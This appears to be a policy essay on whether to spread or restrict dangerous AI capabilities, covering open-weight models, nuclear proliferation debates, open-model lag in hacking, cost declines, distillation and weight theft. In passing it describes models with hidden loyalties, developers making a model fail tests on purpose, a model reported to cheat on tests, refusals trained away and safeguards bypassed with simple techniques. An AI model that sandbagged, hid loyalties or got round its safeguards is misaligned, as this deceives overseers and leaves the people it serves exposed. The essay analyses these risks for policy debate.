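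The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because intruders can break into such models and the models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and repair flaws. A wide community of researchers can also examine an open model and improve its safeguards, as programmers have done with the open-source software that supports most of the internet. The signatories accept that developers can't control a model's weights after releasing them.

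Others worry more about who controls access. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thinks a company that controls access to frontier AI can start to see itself as its governor (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, 2026). He grants that many of the people running the leading AI companies are thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". When Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* warned that hastily restricting open models could leave computer systems less well defended.

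Some signatories also stand to gain from open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi points out that Nvidia benefits if many small developers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi still sees important arguments for openness, including that a variety of models may reduce the concentration of power. Anthropic, the best-known company not to sign, has a commercial interest on the other side because it sells closed models.

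Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban in a reply that the company published, arguing that forbidding American businesses to use open models would be unlikely to affect criminals. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears that it would help attackers more because defences would take too long, which is much the same reason that Hendrycks and colleagues give. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release.

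On this point, the signatories have the better argument about software, and Amodei has the better argument about biology. A small hospital or a volunteer software project can use an open model to look for flaws in its code even if no vetting scheme ever reaches it. But a hospital gains very little protection from an epidemic by downloading a model with advanced knowledge of viruses.

Open weights do less to prevent a coup than their supporters suggest. Someone with a downloaded model and a few rented chips can't match a company running millions of copies of a newer one. Anyone can inspect released weights for a hidden loyalty, but checking the training data is more reliable, and developers need not release that data with the weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend models that refuse to help with a coup as one protection, but if the weights are open, a would-be dictator could train the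 refusals away.

### Several states, several organisations or everyone

"Spreading access" can mean giving a capability to several states, to several vetted organisations, or to everyone. People often use an argument for one of these to support another. For example, the fear that one American company will seize power is a reason to want several American companies to have a capability, but it doesn't justify publishing a model that can help with biological weapons.

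| Argument | Several states | Several vetted organisations | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader could use AI to seize a country | Little help, since each state could have its own coup | Strongest support | Some help, for people with enough computing power |
| One country could dominate the rest | Strongest support | No help if all are in that country | Some help, mainly for states that can't build their own AI |
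| Auditors need AI as good as the developer's | Helps if states test one another's models | Strongest support | Helps only with released models |
| Defenders need what attackers have | Helps national agencies | Helps power companies, hospitals and large software makers | Also helps small users whom nobody would vet |
| Nuclear weapons discouraged war between their holders | Some support, if the comparison holds | None | None |

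*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the danger that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in AI into permanent dominance, for instance by securing rare minerals or the materials for making chips before others saw how important they would become. The remedy would be to spread access among several states. Spreading it among five American companies would not protect China, because one government could command them all. Even two national projects would not protect the citizens of either country from their own leaders.

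Which second state has access matters as much as whether one does. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States and use AI for permanent military superiority or extreme repression, and he would deny China advanced chips to prevent this. He would see a Chinese counterweight as a disaster, and a Chinese official could fairly see an American monopoly the same way. Vetted organisations are easier to agree on, at least within one country, and most of Davidson and colleagues' proposals involve such organisations.

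### What nuclear weapons suggest about more holders

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the world could be safer if more parties held a terrible weapon. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Kenneth Waltz argued that a gradual spread to more states would be better than no spread or a rapid one. He thought that wars often begin because leaders expect to win with few losses or misjudge their opponents, and that nuclear weapons make both mistakes less likely because anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a city.

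Waltz did not think leaders had to be wise for nuclear deterrence to work, only "sensitive to costs". Idi Amin, the brutal ruler of Uganda, quickly stopped provoking Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. A state did not need a large arsenal either. If it hid ten real warheads and ten dummies, an attacker could never be sure of destroying all the real ones. In 1962 the US air force's Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee destroying the rest.

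Waltz also thought nuclear threats had been more effective when only one country could make them. President Truman's threats may have helped push Soviet troops out of Iranian Azerbaijan in 1946. This supports the case against a monopoly, but there is also evidence against that case from the same years. The United States had the only nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use them to rule the world.

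Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that states don't behave like single, rational people. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his later book with Waltz, describes how military organisations follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and tend to learn only after a failure. His evidence comes mostly from the United States, which he considered a hard test for his theory because its civilian leaders had firm control of a professional military.

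American officers repeatedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately starting a war. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, partly because he could not see what the winner would do with a ruined country. The air force planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts from the RAND Corporation appealed to the superiors of the officers resisting them. The navy's leaders did not want the submarine missiles that became the best-protected part of the American arsenal. Sagan expected worse from new nuclear states whose civilian leaders had less control over the military.

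Later events partly supported both Sagan and Waltz. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war the next year in Kargil, a district of Kashmir, in which more than a thousand soldiers died. In *Sagan Responds*, Sagan blames Pakistan's bomb for the war, because Pakistani generals thought it would protect them while they sent troops into Indian territory. But the fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would have predicted. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

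Much of Waltz's argument does not carry over to AI. He wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that states had time to learn caution. An open release can reach every country in a day, so his reasoning counts against it. In his account, leaders also knew roughly what their enemies could do. AI capabilities are much harder to judge, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a developer could hide them or have a model fail its tests on purpose. That brings back the miscalculation that Waltz thought nuclear weapons prevented.

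Nuclear weapons are also most useful when nobody fires them, whereas a state can use AI for hacking every day. Waltz thought that no ruler would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because others might work out who was responsible. States regularly take that risk with cyberattacks because the punishment is usually mild. The loser of a race to superintelligence would also have no equivalent of a nuclear second strike with which to retaliate.

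Waltz's logic is weakest for groups without territory. He argued that rulers are careful because they "want to have a country that they can continue to rule", but a group that wanted mass death would not need to govern anything afterwards. In *Waltz Responds*, part of a 2010 exchange with Sagan, he called terrorists "a big annoyance" and took comfort in their inability to occupy and govern land. Sagan replied that jihadists, left-wing radicals and apocalyptic cults had all tried to get nuclear weapons, and that further spread would improve their chances. A writer in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs also doubted Waltz's suggestion that terrorists would hold back to protect their image, because some religious extremists put other aims first.

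Sagan's premises apply much better to AI. AI companies and intelligence agencies are also organisations with routines, rival departments and staff who protect their careers, so each new holder brings another chance of failure. But a sole holder can fail too, and nobody outside it may have the skill to notice. In Sagan's American cases, presidents and civilian analysts often corrected military officers' mistakes. They did so without a rival arsenal, through authority over the country's only one or access to people who had that authority. His history therefore supports dividing control of a dangerous capability at least as much as it supports limiting the number of holders.

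### How many holders would be safest

An example with invented figures shows how adding holders lowers the risk of an abused monopoly but raises the risk of misuse and theft. Suppose the yearly chance that someone abuses a monopoly is 2% with one holder, 0.5% with two, 0.2% with five and 0.1% with ten. Suppose also that every holder is a state, with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and a 2% chance a year of having the model's weights stolen. The totals combine these chances into the probability of at least one catastrophe.

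| State holders | Monopoly abuse, per year | Misuse by the holders, per year | Total | Total if one terrorist group (5%) also has access | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2% | 18% |
| Two | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 4% | 33% |
| Five | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 5.7% | 9.6% | 64% |
| Ten | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 6.0% | 18% | 87% |

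If no terrorist group has access and the model doesn't leak, adding a second holder removes about two-thirds of the risk. Going from two holders to five barely changes the risk, because the extra misuse cancels the extra protection from monopoly, and going from five to ten raises it. Spreading access can lower the risk by at most about 1.4 percentage points. One terrorist group with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe adds far more risk than that, so giving the model to five states and one such group would be much more dangerous than leaving it with a single state.

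If models can leak, the calculation has to include the terrorist group again. Assuming any leaked copy reaches that group and stays as dangerous as ever, the yearly risk of catastrophe after ten years would be about 3.0% with one holder, 2.4% with two, 3.9% with five and 5.4% with ten. Five holders would by then be riskier than one, although they looked much safer at the start. Better defences could make the leaked model less dangerous in the meantime, which would reduce the risk most for the larger groups of holders.

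These totals count every catastrophe as equally bad. Davidson and colleagues fear that people who seized power with AI could keep it indefinitely, since AI could keep enforcing their rule. If abuse of a monopoly were more than three times as bad as the other catastrophes in the table, it would be better for five states and a terrorist group to have access than for one state alone to have it. People who disagree about spreading access therefore disagree partly about whether a permanent dictatorship would be worse than a terrible attack, which evidence about AI won't settle.

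### Races and collusion

The example also assumes that holders don't affect one another, but rivals may cut corners to stay ahead. Davidson and colleagues accept that merging AI projects could reduce racing, free more money for safety and make theft harder. If having more than one holder led to racing that tripled each holder's misuse risk to 0.3%, the total risk would be about 1.1% with two holders, 1.7% with five and 3.1% with ten. The total with one holder is 2.1%, so two or five would still be safer than one, but ten would not.

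Spreading a capability to another state can be dangerous even before that state acquires it, because a rival may attack to prevent it. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked the Soviet Union to help or at least not interfere. The Soviet Union refused, and Sagan thinks fear of Soviet retaliation was a key reason the attack never came. In 1969 the Soviet military prepared for a similar strike. A government that helped a second state catch up in AI could reduce this danger by doing so openly, but few governments would want to. Competing companies in one country may race just as hard, but they don't use military force against each other.

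Holders may also work together. An old defence against coups is to divide the armed forces so that no one commander controls them all. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of the military, adapts this defence to computing and explains that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Suppose a country could stop a coup through either a court order that company A carried out or a vote in parliament that company B carried out. The plotters would need both companies on their side to block both routes. But if A and B rented their computers from the same cloud provider, the plotters would need only the provider, so the country would effectively have one holder.

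Hidden loyalties in AI models could tie several holders to one company without their knowledge. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company with a large lead in hacking might sabotage its rivals' training, and perhaps even make their models secretly loyal to itself. A rival with its own security team and training data would be harder to compromise than one that had copied the leader's models.

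### Whether checks on one holder would be enough

A government could try to get the benefits of several holders while keeping a single copy of the model. Davidson and colleagues describe many checks that could help, partly in case governments merge the leading projects anyway. One team could write the rules for the model's behaviour, another could turn them into training data and a third could train the model, so that nobody controlled every stage. At least two people would review each piece of code, although two conspirators could still approve each other's work. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so that later tampering would show. The AI could also alert outsiders if someone asked it to help with a coup.

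Legal limits would back up the technical ones. Legislators might have to approve the project's leaders and its most dangerous decisions. Several companies could sell access to a model trained by one project. Davidson and colleagues also propose that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier and bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup.

These checks spread control of a model without creating more copies of it. Protection against monopoly depends on how many independent parties can use the model, inspect it and refuse to cooperate, none of which requires having the weights. Ten auditors working through a monitored service might each raise the alarm, and their access gives a thief no new copy to steal. For capabilities as dangerous as help with biological weapons, this is better than giving ten organisations the weights.

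But a single project is hardest to check when it is far ahead of everyone else, which is also when checks matter most. Outside auditors will then have weaker tools than the people they are auditing, and any AI the project lends them could be secretly loyal as well. Davidson and colleagues also admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the checks on the way to seizing power. They hope governments can set up protections early, before any leader knows who would benefit from not having them. They would still avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary.

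The Quebec Agreement of 1943, which proponents cite as a model for sharing decisions between countries, shows how one country's check on another can fail. The United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent, and a joint committee with a Canadian member oversaw the work. Britain gave its consent before the attacks on Japan in 1945. In January 1948, when Britain still had no bomb of its own, the Americans persuaded it to give up its veto.

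## The case that restriction only buys time

Governments can deter, vet or supervise the holders of a dangerous capability only while there are few enough to keep track of. A fourth camp thinks the number never stays that low for long, because any given capability gets cheaper so quickly that terrorists and criminals will eventually have it too. This camp would use the time before then to make society harder to hurt.

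### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts most of the premises that lead Hendrycks and colleagues to favour nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or even millions. But she thinks that seriously trying to keep models with these capabilities from terrorists indefinitely would fail, and would greatly reduce people's freedom.

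Toner's reason is that once one developer has reached a certain level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. She writes that work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. The cost of training the best model in the world still keeps rising, because developers use more computing power to stay ahead.

Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target follows the best models as they improve. A government that wants to know who is closest to superintelligence, for example, can watch the few companies with the largest data centres. A policy with a fixed-capability target aims to restrict one ability, such as helping a novice attack the US power grid. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough for an attack, so keeping one from them is a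 fixed-capability target and gets harder every year.

Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI chips have the same problem. They might limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

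Toner would use the adaptation buffer as a warning period rather than try to make it permanent. Governments would know what attackers would soon be able to do, and could help power companies rework their security, plan for recovery from a major cyberattack, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to make vaccines quickly. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She would also lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with them.

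Toner concedes that very fast progress could defeat this plan. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would give defenders no warning. She does not apply the argument to AI that escapes human control. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of new technologies, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people.

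Hendrycks and colleagues describe nonproliferation as temporary, though she reads them as wanting to restrict access indefinitely, so their position is closer to hers than she suggests. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, would settle for delaying open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. They still disagree about how much control to accept for each extra month of delay.

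### One chokepoint or many defences

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, access to the model. They warn that one advance that made dangerous models cheap to train could expose everyone at once. Resilience spreads defences across society, so an attacker who has a capable model must still get past a software maker's patches, a hospital's backups or a DNA supplier's checks. Hendrycks and colleagues propose three controls, but one open release bypasses two of them, the protection of weights and the safeguards, and leaves only the tracking of chips.

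Their essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of such action, and think the case for it must be stronger the more of them it has:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that someone expects and not harms that have happened.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model someone else might misuse.
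- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, as Martin (2026) mentions in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Judged by these marks, the order was largely precautionary and fell on a developer and its lawful customers. It only partly has the third mark, because the government acted through export controls, an established legal power.

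Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions. They call export controls on chips a modest step and think testing models before release could give defenders more time. But they worry that restrictions would escalate. To keep a capability from all dangerous people, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology with harmful uses would then bring demands for similar powers.

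People who argue that restriction only buys time draw on two precedents. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from criminals. It controlled exports, proposed that all encryption include a back door for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. The second precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software many strange inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

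Encryption is a weak precedent because it mainly protects the people who use it. Fuzzers are a closer match, since they also help attackers. But a fuzzer only points to a possible flaw, which someone with skill must then turn into an attack. Frontier models can now do that work too, so defenders may not keep the advantage they had. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a rough transition. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

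Some security agencies seem to have reached a similar view. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action on AI-assisted attacks. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that AI is more like malware than uranium, and recommends focusing on securing the cloud services, identity checks and monitoring systems through which people use models. Those measures wouldn't affect a model that runs on a private computer.

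### How far behind open-weight models are

Restricting a closed model delays most non-state groups only until an open-weight model reaches the same level, because no developer can then refuse them access. Testers estimate this lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks and checking how long ago a closed model first did as well as the open one.

Across all skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Such averages may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and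 4.8. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the center had kept private.

The lag in hacking has had more attention. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. For biology there is only a rough estimate, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* attributes to the nonprofit SaferAI.

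| Tester | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
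| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from the release of Mythos 5 to that of the open weights |
| SaferAI, August 2026 (The Next Web) | Biology | GLM-5.2 | A few months |

A lag of a few months can still be a large gap in ability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study in which the length of hacking task that AI can complete doubled every 5.7 months. Open models were about that far behind the best closed models, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, an open model, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

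Testers also disagree about individual models. In September, five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a public test of finding known flaws. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in some tests by the security company Irregular, but carried out multi-stage attacks in others.

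The December result is harder to dismiss. According to Martin, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on a small simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused nothing, so AISI did not need to alter it. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, the network had no defenders, and neither model could break into Zero Energy. But less than six months after the American order barring foreigners from Mythos, anyone in the world could download a comparable model.

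OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. These estimates count from a model's release, but developers have stronger unreleased models, so a capability exists before its release. Only defenders whom the developer tells can use that extra time.

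Estimates for biology are much weaker. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other skills. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it did not check whether the answers were right. If SaferAI's estimate is correct, the buffer that Toner thought had begun in 2025 may have nearly run out for advice about known pathogens, though not for the laboratory skill needed to use that advice.

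Developers can gain a little more time themselves. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to test a model, but too little to repair the systems it could attack. The company also added filters and trained the model to refuse malicious requests. In August, Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that critics replied that such safeguards are hard to enforce after release. Fasano and colleagues later bypassed the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques.

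### What a small group could afford

Even without an open release, a given capability would become cheaper over time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of getting a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. They identified the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

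Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $10 million to reproduce and that a small group can spend $10,000. The cost must then fall a thousandfold. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years this takes is

t = ln(1,000) / ln(r)

With r at 13, the wait is about 2.7 years. The cost would be about $770,000 after one year and $59,000 after two. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slowed steadily between those figures and then held, the wait would still be about 2.7 years.

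Other measurements give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.23-fold on another. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take 2.2 and 5.9 years respectively. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that some of the fall in prices may also come from investors subsidising AI companies.

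The example also favors this camp in one respect, because the 13-fold figure is for the cost of running a model, and reproducing a capability means training one. Training is a single large expense that includes chips, data, failed experiments and skilled staff. Its cost falls as methods and chips improve, but not necessarily at the same speed. If it fell threefold a year, a group would have to wait 6.3 years. Running costs recur with each use, and they fall partly because small models become able to do what only large ones could do before, and partly because companies compete on price.

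A group can download an open-weight model for free, however many millions its developer spent on training. One release can therefore give a group in a day what it would otherwise have waited several years for, which is why the buffer in hacking has lasted months rather than years. A policy that relied on the cost of training would work only as long as every developer that could afford to train such a model kept its weights private.

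A small group can't always run a freely downloadable model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for one consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The strongest open models are far larger. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 needs 320 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of the best gaming card, and Kimi K3 needs nearly ninety times, so a group would need a server full of data-centre chips.

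But it can rent one, or pay a company that already runs the model. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models they resembled. Tracking who owns chips would not catch a customer spending so little. A rule that companies renting out computing power must check their customers might catch one, though a group could look for a provider in a country without the rule.

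### Distillation, theft and smuggling

The lag also depends on how easily followers can copy the leaders. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), published in November, an unnamed American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic have restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competitors.

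Blocking distillation could make the buffer much longer without restricting anyone's research if the American official is right, but the evidence on hacking suggests that it would help less than Washington hopes. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments, which any company with chips and suitable exercises can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 even though Anthropic limited access to Mythos and diverted many hacking questions from its public version to a weaker model. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that outside researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from American models. Z.ai did not comment, and outsiders can't confirm the suspicion or rule it out without seeing the training data.

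Distillation still leaves the follower some way behind, because the stronger model must exist before anyone can copy it, but someone who steals the weights catches up at once. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal them, including bribing employees and compromising suppliers, and concluded that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Developers have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights. Such limits slow theft because the weights are so large. Copying a two-terabyte file takes a little over two days at 10 megabytes a second, but more than seven months at 100 kilobytes a second. Anthropic did not promise that its measures would stop a state that tried to steal the weights.

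Legitimate users have leaked weights too. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. These leaks are another reason to give even trusted partners hosted access instead of copies.

Chips are harder to copy than weights, but people smuggle them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is a serious failure if the aim is to hold back China's frontier developers, but it matters little for terrorists, who can rent the computing power they need.

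### Whether defenders can use the time

A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a gang or an intelligence service, but the number of groups with dangerous AI capabilities still matters. If a model becomes available to ten times as many attackers, defences must cut each attacker's chance of success to about a tenth of what it was to keep the overall risk the same.

Defenders also need to finish before the open model arrives. Suppose a defence takes four years to build after the closed model is released, and an open model follows the closed one by six months. Society is then exposed for three and a half years, and delaying the open release by another year would reduce this to two and a half. Restriction can therefore be useful even when the buffer is short. Each month of delay removes a month of danger until the defence is ready, so the argument for restriction is stronger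 where defences take years than where defenders can catch up in weeks.

Makers of widely used software can move fastest. With early access to Mythos Preview, defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

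The same experiment gives some reason for optimism. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing the Firefox attacks, and about as much on Google's Chrome without success. Attacks on recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on October 27. Both browsers now update every week, and their makers could keep fixes secret until they are ready to ship. These changes take weeks or months, so they fit within the buffer.

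Hospitals, utilities and local governments can't change so quickly. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a hospital can't adapt in a week, the time a ransomware crew might need to change its tactics. Physical damage takes even longer to repair. In 2024, American utilities waited more than two years on average for a new transformer. A buffer of four to seven months is enough time to make backups and rehearse a shutdown, but not to replace a control system.

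Governments have paid for some of this work. The US infrastructure law of 2021 provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, about $2,800 a year for each of the country's roughly 90,000 local governments. Kapoor and Narayanan call the American record on resilience underwhelming. They cite a letter in which members of Congress urged better coordination on cyber risks, but note that it was only a letter. In December 2026, The Record reported that a House spending bill would extend the main law on sharing information about cyberattacks only briefly.

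They think the reason is political. Resilience needs Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals, utilities and companies to act together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This explains why governments neglect resilience, but it also weakens the case for relying on it, because a plan that depends on unusually good government may continue to be neglected for the same reason.

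Defences against disease are slower than software repairs, which cost almost nothing to copy, unlike vaccines. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised a fully tested vaccine in December. That was exceptionally fast, but the virus had already spread around the world. In May 2025 the US health department announced a universal flu vaccine programme that aimed for approval in 2029. Three months later the department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt most quickly to a new disease.

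Other biological defences could be ready sooner, because an attacker needs more than a model's advice. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. Suppliers can screen orders with existing software, so the delay is mostly political. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

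Toner's reasoning therefore supports different policies for the two dangers. A short delay before open release may be enough for hacking skills, since software makers can repair many flaws within months. Knowledge of how to make pathogens calls for a much longer delay, because defences against them take years to develop. A developer could leave that knowledge out of the training data and still publish a model that is good at finding software flaws. Someone with biological data and enough computing power could train the knowledge back in, but that takes more skill and money than downloading a model that already has it.

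## What terrorists and criminals have done with AI so far

A longer buffer helps most if terrorists and criminals quickly use whatever models they can get. Until 2026 researchers knew little about how quickly they did this, because nearly all the evidence came from what groups and their supporters posted online, and most of it concerned propaganda. ADF Magazine (2026) reports that in 2023 Islamic State put out a guide to using generative AI securely, and that in February 2024 a media group associated with al-Qaida announced an AI workshop. As late as December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that militant groups lagged behind China, Russia and Iran, and that the more sophisticated uses of AI were still "aspirational" for these groups. Online posts would not show a commander asking a chatbot about a captured gun, but later interviews in Nigeria indicated that one movement had been doing this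 since at least 2024.

### Boko Haram's AI teams

Boko Haram is a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). The conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

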